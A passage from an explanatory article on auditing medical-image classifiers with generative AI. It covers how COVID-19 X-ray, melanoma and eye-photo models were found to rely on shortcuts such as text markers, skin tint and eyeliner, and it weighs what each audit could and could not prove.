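| US hospital and article figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Spanish sources | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so about half or more of the apparent skill disappeared. The drop also occurred with nine other network designs, including three built for COVID-19. It remained when only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease were counted. This check tested whether the drop came from the datasets defining a positive case differently, since some patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs.

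These tests showed that the classifiers used something specific to the sources. To find out what it was, DeGrave made saliency maps and trained a CycleGAN on each dataset. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted the text markers that label the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted the edges of the image and the shoulders. The CycleGANs clouded or cleared the lungs, added or removed text markers, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

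The CycleGAN had no access to the classifiers, so its images alone could show only how the two collections differed. DeGrave therefore ran the classifiers on the translated images, keeping the original labels. The AUC fell from 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14, so the classifiers now usually ranked images labeled positive below those labeled negative. DeGrave took this as evidence that the CycleGAN had altered most of the features the classifiers used.

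The result proves that the changes together were enough to reverse the ranking, but not which of them mattered. Because the CycleGAN changed the text markers and the lungs at once, a classifier that used only the markers and one that used only the lungs would both have reversed their predictions. The CycleGAN may also have missed some of the features in use, since altering the most influential ones may be enough to reverse the ranking. A faint pattern hidden in the images could also have contributed.

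In the decisive step, DeGrave edited real X-rays, swapping the text markers between a positive and a negative image. In another negative image, DeGrave copied the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive collection. The classifier's output, converted here from log-odds to probabilities, changed as follows.

| Edit to a real X-ray | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
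|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives a marker from a positive one | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Positive image receives a marker from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved up | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a classifier, so DeGrave repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Almost none had as large an effect as the targeted edit. In a random sample of 20 X-rays for each type of edit, the targeted edit always had a larger effect than the average random patch.

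The edits confirm that the classifiers used both features, but neither feature fully explains the classifications, because two of the three images in the table kept their original classification by a wide margin. Training new classifiers on images cropped to their central 75%, which removed the markers, did not improve results on the other dataset. DeGrave suggests that the new classifiers relied on other shortcuts.

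Changing the training data had more effect. DeGrave trained classifiers on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Their AUC was 0.79 on new images from those hospitals and 0.80 on the dataset from the US hospital and the articles. The 0.80 was better than the 0.70 reached by the earlier Spanish classifiers, which were trained on about 20 times as many images. With most of the difference between the sources of positive and negative images removed, the classifiers no longer scored near-perfectly on new images from familiar sources.

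Testing a classifier at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. In both original datasets, for example, a larger share of men than women had COVID-19. Networks of the same design could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, at both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. This shows that sex was available as a shortcut, though not that the COVID-19 classifiers used it.

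The brightness of the borders is also unconfirmed because nobody edited the borders separately, although both the saliency maps and the CycleGAN highlighted them. The clouding of the lungs, the one medically sensible finding, is unconfirmed for the same reason.

### Skin-cancer classifiers described by dermatologists

A CycleGAN's images may show differences that a classifier ignores. In their next audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used Progressive Exaggeration, which trains the generator with the classifier's output. They published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

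They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it:

- DeepDerm, a reconstruction of a well-known academic classifier from 2017;
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier from 2018, a later version of which received approval for use in Europe;
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps;
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

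For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument placed on the skin. Each generator produced a more benign and a more malignant version of the same lesion.

DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator. In the original method, it can reward changes typical of the requested bin that don't affect the classifier's output. Their discriminator does not receive the bin and evaluates only whether the image looks real. They say that every attribute that differs between the two versions must therefore affect the classifier's output.

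That claim is too strong, as the earlier example of chest drains shows. Half of the X-rays have fluid, and a drain appears in 80% of those with fluid and 10% of the rest, so 5% of all real X-rays show a drain without fluid. If a generator adds or removes fluid in response to random requests but leaves every drain alone, 22.5% of its images will show a drain without fluid. A discriminator can detect this excess without knowing the bin, so the generator can still improve its loss by removing the drain along with the fluid. The new design may reduce such changes, because the discriminator no longer has to learn what is typical of each bin, but it cannot rule them out.

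Two dermatologists then compared about 960 pairs of images without knowing which version the classifier considered malignant. They first described the differences in their own words, and the team grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs. The dermatologists could therefore report attributes nobody had anticipated, but not patterns too faint to see. The pairs came from 192 images for which the generators for all five classifiers had produced convincing results, so the findings may not apply to images that are harder to alter.

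| Attribute | Usual effect on the classifiers | Confirmed on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | No |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | No |
| Pinker background skin | Differs between classifiers | Yes |
| Hair | More benign in dermoscopic images | No |
| Brown spots on the background skin | Differs between classifiers | No |
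| Darker background skin in photographs | More malignant | No |

For every classifier, the dermatologists noted a darker lesion in most pairs. They use that sign themselves, along with the number of colours. ModelDerm's exception occurred on a type of image absent from its training data. The attributes of the background skin are harder to justify medically. Hair might indicate where on the body a lesion is, and brown spots might reflect age or sun exposure, but neither appears in guidelines for diagnosing melanoma.

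To test the findings, the team shifted the colour of 20,260 real dermoscopic images and reran every classifier on them. The predictions changed in the directions the generated images had suggested. For example, a pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter the result for the same lesion.

The test also showed that how often an attribute changes does not measure its importance. Pinker skin appeared most often in the pairs for SIIM-ISIC (42%), but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, lowering its output by up to 0.17 on average.

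DeGrave and colleagues chose colour because a program can change it without changing anything else. They could not reliably edit most other attributes separately, so their findings about those attributes rest on the generated images. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior researchers, told Stanford HAI that a classifier had made "an incorrect association" between hairiness and the likelihood of melanoma. That may be true, but the generator could also have learned that hair is less common around melanomas and removed it to make the images realistic.

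Photographing the same lesion before and after shaving would show whether hair influences a classifier's output. DeGrave recounts a similar test with surgical ink, in which an earlier team drew markings on patients' skin, compared a commercial classifier's outputs before and after, and found that the ink influenced them.

The darker background skin matters most for fairness. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. If the classifiers treat darker skin as a sign of cancer, they may produce more false alarms for people with dark skin. But the darker skin in the generated images could also reflect dim lighting, and the colour test changed only the tint. Darkening real photographs would show the effect of lighting, but measuring the effect of skin tone would require comparing similar lesions on people with different skin tones.

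When DeGrave and colleagues retrained a generator from scratch, the same attributes varied between the benign and malignant versions it generated. The list of attributes is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still include features that every generator learns from the same images.

### Eyeliner, collarbones and a panel of experts

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes how researchers at Google applied StylEx, which changes one feature at a time, to classifiers for eight prediction tasks on eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. StylEx selected the features that most affected each classifier. A panel that included doctors and social scientists then discussed what the features might mean and how they might have come to predict the label.

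Some tasks served as positive controls because doctors already knew a visible sign that a good classifier could use. StylEx found the spoke-like clouding of a cataract, the widened retinal veins of smokers and the enlarged left side of the heart in abnormal X-rays. These results show that StylEx can draw known signs and that drawing them changes the classifier's output. As with any StylEx edit, an unnoticed change in the image could cause part of the effect.

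Doctors are not trained to perform some of the other tasks, such as estimating blood values from a photograph of the eye. Thicker eyeliner lowered the predicted level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, probably because women wear make-up more often than men and tend to have less haemoglobin. Predictions of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, were higher when the eyelid margin was paler. The panel could not dismiss this as a quirk of the data, because earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the glands in the eyelid.

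Lang and Cole-Lewis stress that the method does not establish causes. Eyeliner could lower the classifier's haemoglobin prediction without lowering haemoglobin itself. A researcher could test the effect on the prediction by photographing the same people with and without eyeliner and comparing the outputs. A similar test would show whether the classifier uses the paleness of the eyelid margin, but only a study of patients could show whether diabetes causes that paleness.

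The team checked one finding against real data. Earlier studies had found that classifiers can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists do not learn to do. StylEx linked the prediction to lower collarbones. Collarbone position also differs between X-rays taken from behind, usually of patients who can stand, and those taken from the front in a hospital bed. In this dataset, racial proportions differed between the two kinds of X-ray in the direction expected from the collarbone finding.

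This check explains how collarbone position could help to predict race in these data, but not how much the classifier depends on that position. Testing the classifier separately on each kind of X-ray would give an indication. If its accuracy fell sharply within each kind, it had probably been relying on how the hospital took the picture. If its accuracy stayed high, most of its information must have come from elsewhere.
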